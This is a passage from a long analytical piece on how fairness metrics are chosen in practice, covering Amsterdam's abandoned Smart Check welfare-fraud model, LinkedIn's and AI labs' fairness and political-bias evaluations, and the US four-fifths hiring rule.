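People can also misjudge a system because they misunderstand it. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose that people compare a system with their mental picture of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. They have not tested this, but it is plausible. An applicant who believes a bank's software uses her nationality will find it unfair even if the software has no access to that information. Lindermayr and colleagues would require a fair system to pass both a formal check and an assessment by the people it affects. Taken strictly, the second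 requirement means a false rumour could make a system unfair, which is presumably why they also want those people to be well informed.

The participants' reasons may be more useful to a designer than their votes. Fifteen people asked for a check on telephone registration that experts would probably have overlooked, and a bank can now test whether that information predicts repayment or only penalises people for a gap in a form. One participant remarked that credit history and employment depend partly on age. That objection would be just as good if the other 17 had disagreed, and a bank should take it seriously before adopting conditional statistical parity.

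## Amsterdam's welfare check: a documented choice of metric

The people in those studies were mostly discussing a model that would never score them. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients advised the city on a model it intended to use on people in their position. Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) flagged welfare applications that seemed to need investigation. The city began work on it in 2019, tried it on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

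Amsterdam officials gave journalists the code, the documents and several versions of the model, so outsiders can see which fairness metric the city chose, why, and what happened next. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reported the story in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* for MIT Technology Review, and the Pulitzer Center republished it. Lighthouse Reports, a partner in the investigation, published the error rates. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned totals for each group.

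### A model for the first screening

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could do better.

At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures a city policy adviser gave Guo and colleagues. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year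 and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as her assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Because of the first check, a wrong flag did not always lead to a full investigation.

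The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a broader category than fraud. The city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to treat that group as riskier. The past cases were also unlike ordinary applications, since more than half of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

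### What the Participation Council changed

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups.

Officials presented the model to the Council in autumn 2021, explaining its purpose, its data and their analysis of bias. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, lists three objections. The Council thought treating age and some other variables as signs of risk was discriminatory. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, given how few applications were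 irregular, and it objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

According to the Council's letter, about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 applications, that would be 30. A model that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would make 24 correct flags and 97 wrong ones. Making the wrong flags equally common in every group would not reduce their number. The city could reply that it was looking for serious errors as well as fraud, and that caseworkers already sent many people to investigators needlessly. But that reply compares the model with the caseworkers, as the officials were doing, while the Council was asking whether the city should use such a model at all.

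In response to the Council's advice, the developers dropped age and other variables that might introduce bias, and used fewer variables overall. These changes, like the rules many of the Glasgow participants wrote, applied to the model's inputs and guaranteed little about its results.

The city chose the fairness metric and went ahead with the project despite the Council's letter. Elected members of the city council had even less influence, since they heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The public register entry described the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but it omitted the metric behind that claim and which groups would gain or lose. Wong's publicity condition would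 require disclosing both.

### Two metrics from one decision tree

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Its reason was moral, since a needless investigation harms the person investigated and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought that metric concerned the efficiency of the model's predictions more than their overall effect on vulnerable groups.

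*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its own developers, includes a decision tree from the University of Chicago for choosing a fairness metric. When a system can hurt the people it selects and the designers trust its records, the last question in the tree is which people the designers are most concerned about.

| Whom the designers are most concerned about | Metric to equalise |
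|---|---|
| Everyone in the group, whatever they have done | False positive share |
| People the system flags | False discovery rate |
| People who did not warrant a flag | False positive rate |

The handbook also recommends that data scientists, decision-makers and a representative sample of affected people meet to discuss what fairness means to them. By the time the handbook came out in May 2022, the Participation Council had stopped engaging with Smart Check.

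Another team in the same city used the same tree but chose a different metric. Its model helped inspectors decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. In a blog post for the City of Amsterdam, members of the team explain that an investigation burdens a citizen and should take place only when necessary. They concluded that the model's treatment of people who had done nothing wrong mattered most, so they and the model's "business stakeholders" chose the false positive rate.

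Both teams wanted to protect people from needless investigations, but the welfare team considered the burden on whole communities and the rental team the burden on innocent individuals. Each team used the tree to find the metric that matched its concern, but the tree contained no reason to prefer one concern to the other.

### The first model's errors

The city tested the first model in May 2022. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

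| Metric | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch figure divided by Dutch figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three metrics, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. An auditor who thought the grounds for suspicion should be equally strong for everyone flagged would have concluded that the model was unfair to the Dutch.

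The measured size of the bias also depends on the metric. Non-Dutch applicants fared 29% worse on the city's metric but 70% worse on the false positive rate. The figures differ because the two groups had different base rates, which one can work out from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that did not warrant investigation, which is 40% for the non-Dutch and 53% for the Dutch. The base rates, meaning the proportions that did warrant investigation, were therefore about 60% and 47%. Out of 1,000 people in each group, the results would look like this.

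| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation | 597 | 470 |
| Correctly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Did not warrant investigation | 403 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |

The non-Dutch group had more wrong flags than the Dutch group, and fewer innocent people. Even if the city had made the number of wrong flags equal, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch applicant, a ratio of about 1.3. The rental team treated any ratio above 1.25 as discrimination, so a model that fully satisfied the welfare team's metric would have failed the rental team's test.

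This disagreement would probably have mattered less in daily use. If the base rates were 10% and 5%, for example, two groups with equal false positive shares would have false positive rates that differed by only 6%, because nearly everyone in both groups would be innocent. The two metrics diverged so far in the test because so many of the test applications warranted investigation.

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' mistakes, by contrast, more often affected women and people with Dutch nationality.

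### Reweighting the past

The developers tried to remove the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, for example, that the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled. The developers could count each labelled Western case and each unlabelled non-Western case as 1.25 cases, and every other case as 0.83. Each group would then count as 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled cases, and the model would be less likely to associate non-Western applicants with problems.

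The method worked by the city's metric, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, probably because flags against non-Dutch people had been more reliable from the start, and when the model flagged fewer non-Dutch people, the strongest cases against them remained.

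Reweighting by nationality also affected groups the developers had not considered. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city later told the journalists that its own analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Lighthouse Reports describes the trade-off between metrics as "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ, so that reducing bias on one metric always increases it on another. This is stronger than the theorem, which establishes only that an imperfect system cannot close all the gaps completely. In the table above, suppose that better data let the model find 50 more of the Dutch cases that warranted investigation and avoid 10 of the wrong flags against non-Dutch people.

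| Gap between the groups, in points | First model | With better data |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 2.5 |

All four gaps shrink, and nobody is more likely to be wrongly flagged than before. Reweighting could not be expected to do this, because it gave the model no new information. The trade-off that Lighthouse Reports observed was real, but it resulted from this method and these data.

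Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally for nearly two years when he saw the plan in February 2023. In a letter to officials, he warned that reweighting might help migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Stewart's proof about overlapping groups supports the general point. The totals the city gave the journalists cover eight characteristics, such as gender and citizenship, one at a time, so they do not show whether his warning was right about Smart Check. De Zwart also doubted that a government is entitled to use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, a more basic objection that no metric could answer.

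### The live pilot

Published accounts differ on when the pilot took place. Guo and colleagues give March 2023 as the planned start, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July, Openresearch.amsterdam April to August, and Lighthouse Reports June to August. The city may have started with a limited set of applications, as Guo and colleagues describe, and checked all applications only from June.

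The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers kept screening applications alongside the model. Guo and colleagues write that a human reviewed each application at the same time. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

The sources disagree most seriously about the results. Lighthouse Reports found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence, since it published its data and code while the city's account contains no figures. But Lighthouse Reports got its data from the city, which could not fully reproduce some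 of its own earlier results.

Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra flags. The model was trained on records in which more than half the cases were investigation-worthy, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, though it would have been easy to raise.

The bias was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Both gaps reversed the first model's and ran in the same direction as the caseworkers'. In its evaluation, however, the city called the analysis of bias inconclusive.

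These two descriptions may be compatible, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, a 22% gap would mean 44 women and 36 men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The gaps that Lighthouse Reports measured did occur, but a pilot of this size could easily leave officials unsure whether they would persist.

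### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city had required certainty that the model did not discriminate unintentionally, and officials could not provide it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have preferred about 12 more months of testing.

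The city council agreed to the decision the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, after both decisions. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

Supporters of consultation can point out that the Participation Council asked for this outcome 20 months earlier. Agreeing then would have saved the city money and spared some applicants from being wrongly flagged. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with "a crucial role" in the project's development, which is fair with regard to the variables. But the city stopped because of the results of a pilot the Council had asked it not to run. De Koning doubts that the Council, which ceased to exist in 2024, would ever have supported Smart Check, and one of its members, Anke van der Vliet, recalls that everyone on it opposed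 the idea. The Council may well have been right, but its advice is evidence about whether to build such a system, not about how well consultation selects a metric.

People who would start from values can point out that the city gave a moral reason for its metric and could explain why it preferred that metric to an alternative. But the reason, "Spread the burden evenly", was incomplete. It is compatible with both the false positive share and the false positive rate until someone specifies who should share the burden. It also doesn't address how large the burden should be. If needless investigations are harmful, the city had as much reason to limit their number as to spread them evenly, and a model could satisfy the metric perfectly while doubling the wrong flags in every group. IJmker thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions it had never settled, such as when profiling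 is justified and what counts as bias.

A better metric would probably not have saved Smart Check. The reweighted model met the city's metric on past data but failed it on live applications, and nothing suggests that results on another metric would have carried over better.

### Back to the caseworkers

When the pilot ended, caseworkers resumed the screening. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, sees returning to the old process as a decision in itself, though the city hardly treated it as one. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

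It is a good question, since the caseworkers could not have met the city's demand for certainty either. But de Zwart's second argument partly answers it. A city that replaces one flawed process with another takes on costs and new risks, so it needs evidence that the new process is better. The pilot did not clearly provide any. That is a reason not to adopt the model, but it doesn't excuse leaving the old process as it was.

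The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, an unfinished draft of a 2024 letter to the city council, describes how the welfare department tries to prevent bias among its staff. A second employee checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. None of these measures involves comparing error rates between groups, which the city did for Smart Check. The draft also reports 301 complaints over three years about how staff had treated people, and only four since 2020 whose description used the word "discrimination". Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of bias, because a woman whom a caseworker wrongly flags cannot tell whether women are wrongly flagged more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June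 2025.

Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with different problems, including benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the constant demand for paperwork. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. Such a system would also make mistakes and need a fairness metric, but the handbook's decision tree would lead to a different one, because the people with the strongest complaint would be those the system failed to find.

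## How companies choose a fairness metric

Companies are rarely as open about their choice of metric as Amsterdam was. They publish advice, test results and descriptions of their own methods. Researchers have learned some of the rest by interviewing the people who build the systems.

### Advice that keeps the decision inside the company

Fairlearn's *How to talk and write about fairness in AI* is a style guide for contributors to an open-source project on assessing AI systems. Contributors have to make clear that no single definition of fairness suits every system, and that any numerical definition leaves out things like due process and remedies for past injustice. The guide recommends "stakeholders" over "users", because a system can harm people who never use it. It covers only wording, so it doesn't address who should choose the definition.

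Anand Rao and Ilana Golbin of the consulting firm PwC call fairness "a social construct" in *What is fair when it comes to AI bias?*, a strategy+business article from about 2019. They tell business leaders to select a definition together with their data scientists. Their example is a credit card company whose marketing team wants to issue as many cards as possible and whose risk team wants to avoid losses. The two teams have to find a balance that everyone can accept.

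That balance determines how many cards the company issues, but not whether it treats men and women fairly. Its error rates for men and women could be equal or unequal whether it approved 30% of applicants or 60%. Rao and Golbin also want the teams to identify the people the decision will affect, but they don't suggest consulting them. If fairness is a social construct, it is unclear why two departments of a credit card company should be the ones to define it.

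### What practitioners report

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners, whose work spanned 23 countries, for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Participants understood that fairness had several dimensions, but some initially confused it with accuracy or were unsure about the metrics. Much of their practical work on fairness was cleaning, balancing and adding to data. This can improve a model, but it doesn't replace choosing a metric. For example, a lender's model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still wrongly refuse women more often than men.

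The practitioners applied these methods inconsistently and often put model performance, deadlines and unfinished features ahead of fairness. They also complained of unclear definitions and little support in choosing metrics. Boufaied and colleagues quote another study's requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A developer cannot test this without knowing what to compare, and a lender who took it literally could hardly assess whether applicants could repay.

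Even specialists can confuse the terms. Boufaied and colleagues first treat statistical parity and demographic parity as one definition, as is usual, but later describe them as two definitions that are very unlikely to both hold. They recommend that teams agree on a definition with all relevant stakeholders early in a project. Their examples of stakeholders are developers, policymakers, AI experts and lawyers, and don't include the people the system will judge.

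Experts choose metrics partly for convenience. Luo and colleagues, who ran the Glasgow studies, cite research showing that experts often favour group metrics such as statistical parity, which are easy to implement and common in compliance work. The metrics that Luo's participants liked best, such as counterfactual fairness, need more information or work. The participants didn't have to implement the metrics, which may explain part of the gap between the public's preferences and those of experts.

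In 2019, Holstein and colleagues published a study based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 machine learning practitioners. According to Boufaied and colleagues, the study found that researchers were concentrating on metrics and methods for removing bias from algorithms, while practitioners cared more about collecting better data and auditing systems when they knew little about their users' demographics. Without demographic data, a team cannot compute most group metrics, whatever its values.

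Companies may also ask their own staff what other people need. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes interviews with 23 employees of Kiva, a platform where people make small loans. The employees discussed how to weigh the interests of lenders, borrowers and lending partners, but none of those groups took part directly. The employees presumably knew a good deal about borrowers, but a borrower might have ranked the interests differently.

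Such interviews can show how a team works, but not how common its practices are. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people across 23 countries, roughly one per country.

### LinkedIn's default

LinkedIn has published an unusually full account of its choice in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023). The paper begins with a recruiter who searches for candidates and gets a list of 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the qualified people, the list may be accurate, but it also reproduces whatever kept women out of the field. One could leave the list alone or raise the number of women on it, and either option could be considered fair.

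LinkedIn requires its AI to treat members equally and deals with unequal outcomes through a separate "product equity" strategy. For example, a recruiter can see a message that women are underrepresented in a search, with a suggestion to broaden the criteria. Engineers are responsible only for equal treatment, because Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues think engineers cannot know enough about each product's context to make consequential trade-offs between definitions of fairness.

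LinkedIn has two defaults for the AI itself. When a system distributes something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results, the default is predictive parity. For other systems, such as those that recommend jobs to members, LinkedIn checks that they perform above a minimum standard for every group. In the four-part framework, the first default follows the pattern of equality and the second resembles sufficiency.

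LinkedIn applies predictive parity to scores, which makes it close to calibration within groups. With Y for the outcome, A for the group and Ŷ for the score, the condition is

Y ⊥ A | Ŷ

The formula means that among people with the same score, the outcome doesn't depend on the group. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe it as similar scores for equally qualified candidates, which is a different condition. In Stewart and colleagues' example of two groups of three people, the scores satisfy the formula, yet someone who has the predicted property scores half as high in one group as in the other. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' description better fits equalised odds, a metric LinkedIn considered but did not adopt.

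LinkedIn chose the default partly because it doesn't want its algorithms to add to existing inequality, and partly because it wants one rule that engineers can apply across many products. It also cites consistency with the Responsible AI Standard of its parent company, Microsoft. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that predictive parity may preserve the status quo and can harm underrepresented groups, and they call accepting this "a conscious choice".

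This division resembles Kuppler and colleagues' distinction between prediction and allocation, and it has the same weakness. A ranking largely determines who gets seen, so ranking by score already distributes opportunities before any product team steps in. Protecting disadvantaged groups therefore depends on the product equity strategy, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues leave mostly to future work.

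They warn that if members of a group have rarely used the site, the system has little evidence that anyone will respond to them, so it gives them low scores and seldom shows them. Predictive parity cannot correct this, because the outcomes that would prove the scores wrong never occur. They suggest setting aside a small share of sessions, say 5%, to show people who may be qualified but whom the system has too little data to score reliably. If some of them do well, the system learns from the results.

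LinkedIn promised to seek feedback from members, customers, advocacy groups and social scientists as its approach developed. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues do not report that any of these people helped to choose the default.

According to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Meta also built on predictive parity but checked it near the cut-off where a yes-or-no decision changes. Google extended equal opportunity into a metric it called "conditional equality", which is meant to close gaps in false positive rates. Differences between the companies' products may explain some of this variation, but a general commitment to fairness did not lead all three to the same metric.

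### Applying the default

LinkedIn tested its approach on "People Also Viewed", a feature that recommends profiles similar to the one a member is looking at. The scores were too low for women, who went on to form more connections than men with the same score. LinkedIn put the gap at 13.3%.

LinkedIn first tried to close the gap without using gender to adjust scores, but the best attempt left a gap of 10.7%. Recalibrating the scores separately for men and women removed the gap in tests on past data and reduced it in a live experiment. Clicks and other actions on recommended profiles also rose by 2% in that experiment. The company therefore used gender to achieve what it calls equal treatment. The adjustment raised women's scores, but the same kind of adjustment would lower them in Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring example.

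Higher scores would make women more visible, and LinkedIn worried that this might expose them to harassment, so it compared how women responded under the old and new models.

| Women's responses | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Connection requests accepted | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| Messages answered | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Requests reported as unwanted, per 100,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

LinkedIn concluded that the change had no harmful side effects. Its check was more informative than the fairness metric alone, but it relied on clicks. If a woman ignores an unpleasant message without reporting it, her experience barely affects these figures. LinkedIn could have learned about such messages by asking some of the women affected.

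### Measuring fairness by race

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn measures fairness by race and ethnicity in the United States. Only about 6% of US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, and those who have may differ from those who haven't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected figures gave the right direction of bias but not a reliable estimate of its size.

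LinkedIn now uses census data to estimate, from a member's surname and location, the probability that she belongs to each of six groups, and combines these estimates with the volunteered answers. It never assigns anyone to a single group. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to a group, and the system serves the first and third well but not the second. The group's rate of good service is (0.9 + 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 67%. The team that holds the demographic estimates and the team that holds the system's results exchange only encrypted data, and LinkedIn deletes the individual estimates afterwards.

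Privacy also affects which metrics are practical. The encryption lets the teams add numbers and multiply them by constants but not divide or compare them, so LinkedIn had to rework its metrics. Its current metrics include an outcome test for ranked lists and a minimum quality of service, which appear to continue the two defaults from 2023.

Osoba and colleagues mention consultations with internal stakeholders and external experts, which informed the design of the measurement system, in particular the rule that demographic estimates must be temporary. These consultations are better evidence of outside advice than the 2023 promise, but the advice was about how to measure race safely, not which metric to use.

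### Chatbots and users' names

A chatbot writes a different answer to almost every request and rarely approves or rejects anyone, so someone must decide what worse treatment would be before anyone can count false positives.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) concerns "first-person fairness", meaning how a chatbot treats its own users rather than people an institution is judging. The researchers compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request from users with different names, such as John and Amanda. A second language model rated whether the differences between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. It also looked for patterns across millions of real requests, so the researchers didn't have to read private conversations.

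Accuracy and overall quality did not vary with the gender, race or ethnicity that a name suggested. The grader found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and up to about 1% in some areas for older models. OpenAI added the test to its standard evaluations and said it would use it to inform decisions about releasing future models.

This is a swap test, like Verma and Rubin's change of an applicant's sex, except that a difference counts as unfair only if it is harmful, so the result depends heavily on how "harmful" is defined. Human raters agreed with OpenAI's grader more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race and ethnicity. OpenAI accepts that "harmful stereotype" still needs a better definition. For example, when asked for a story, ChatGPT more often wrote about a female protagonist if the user's name sounded female. OpenAI notes that some users might welcome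 such differences and others might not. That seems a good reason to ask users, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

### Political even-handedness

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias that measure different things, OpenAI's in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", so Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to publish as well as moral ones.

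| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| What the grader judges | Each answer, for five kinds of bias | Whether answers to two opposing requests are equally helpful |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Source of the standard | OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec | Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours |

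OpenAI's test measures five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing political questions without good reason. Anthropic also tracks refusals and whether answers acknowledge opposing views, but its main measure is the comparison of pairs.

A chatbot could do well on Anthropic's test and badly on OpenAI's. If it stirred up angry left-wing and right-wing users to the same degree, its answers might be equally detailed and well argued, which would make them even-handed by Anthropic's main measure. But OpenAI would mark down every one for amplifying the user's view. LinkedIn's two defaults differ in much the same way, since one compares groups and the other sets a standard that everyone should get.

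OpenAI found that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. On Anthropic's measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced many of these, but the companies' definitions matter more here than the ranking.

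Anthropic defends its definition on moral grounds, saying that a model fails to respect users' independence, and doesn't help them form their own judgements, if it argues more persuasively for one side. But this reason doesn't determine what to measure. Anthropic explains that hardly any model would pass if it required too many similarities between paired answers, while a crude measure such as length would miss subtle bias, so it chose a compromise between thoroughness and what models could achieve. It also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that very different measures might give different results.

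The choice of grader matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, more than the 85% Anthropic observed with human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement between models suggests that their grading is consistent, but two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement over the definition of even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

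OpenAI sought some outside views before it published its test. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) mentions that feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations across the political spectrum were informing how the company evaluated its models, but doesn't specify what changed as a result. In its later account of the test, OpenAI traces the five kinds of bias to patterns in its models' answers and the standard of objectivity to the Model Spec.

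### Asking the public about a chatbot's rules

Both companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which people voted on principles through the online platform Polis. As *CALMA* (2025) describes, Anthropic used the votes to draw up a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, or better. But the principles most participants chose would apply to everyone who uses the model, including people who had rejected them. This is the same problem as with the panel that votes to put the burden on a minority, except that a chatbot's rules can affect millions of people who had no vote.

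OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise that was closer to a survey. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the Spec's principles of fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

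The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it means that a person and the model ranked two answers in the same order, guessing would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI also notes that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the rules.

Researchers at OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, some with the help of a language model, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarize the results in the same way. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any topic or politician. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI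 rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for adults until it had done more work on safeguards.

OpenAI may well have been right about political targeting. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who likes a tailored speech may not have considered how millions of such speeches would affect an election. But participants had influence and no power to decide. They didn't discuss their reasons with one another, the same problem Wong saw in polls on fairness, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's limitations.

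In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in such exercises. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update to the Spec that covers relationships with teenage users, false premises and clarity about what the model can do. The entry does not attribute any of these changes to public input.

### What fixed each metric

None of these companies reports that the people affected chose its metric, or even chose between two candidates.

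| Case | Stated basis for the metric | Reported outside input |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's rankings | Equal treatment, with a rule engineers can apply widely | Expert advice on measuring race privately |
| ChatGPT and users' names | Avoiding harmful stereotypes | Human ratings used to check the grader |
| ChatGPT and politics | Objectivity, as the Model Spec defines it | Feedback sessions with unspecified effects |
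| Claude and politics | Respect for users' independence | None on the definition |

Stated values influenced the choice of metric more than consultation did, but neither determined it. Someone committed to equal treatment could choose either equalised odds or predictive parity, and someone who respects users' independence could grade either single answers or pairs. In each case the company's staff chose between the options, considering what they could measure and what their systems could achieve. The teams that Boufaied and colleagues studied often had neither a clear account of values nor a consultation to guide them.

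These are the companies' own accounts, so there may have been consultations they did not publish. Companies willing to explain their metrics have probably also thought about them more carefully than most. The law partly determines whether a company is free to choose its metric and whether it has to explain the choice.

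## Laws and standards that fix or leave open the metric

A US employer that screens job applicants with software has had less freedom to choose a fairness metric than LinkedIn had with its rankings. In 1978 federal agencies told employers to compare the rates at which they select people of each race, sex and ethnic group. Because regulators had chosen this comparison, employers didn't have to consult applicants about it or derive it from a theory of justice. The guidance stood until December 2026, when the main agency behind it voted to withdraw it.

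### The four-fifths guideline

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The best-known provision is the four-fifths rule, which appears in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010). If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact".

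Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67, which is below 0.8. The employer could reach 0.8 by hiring four more women or five fewer men.

The rule is statistical parity with a tolerance, so it ignores whether applicants could do the job. An employer with the invented bank's selection rates, 60% and 40%, would also have a ratio of 0.67, even if it satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity as the bank did. An employer with a perfect test would have the same ratio if 60% of one group and 40% of the other were qualified.

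The 80% figure did not come from a moral argument. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to California regulators in 1972 and could find no official justification for it. According to an anecdotal account they quote, one group wanted 70%, another wanted 90%, and the drafters chose the midpoint. The drafters also needed a check that enforcement staff could do without statistical training. Later, the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to pick out the serious ones.

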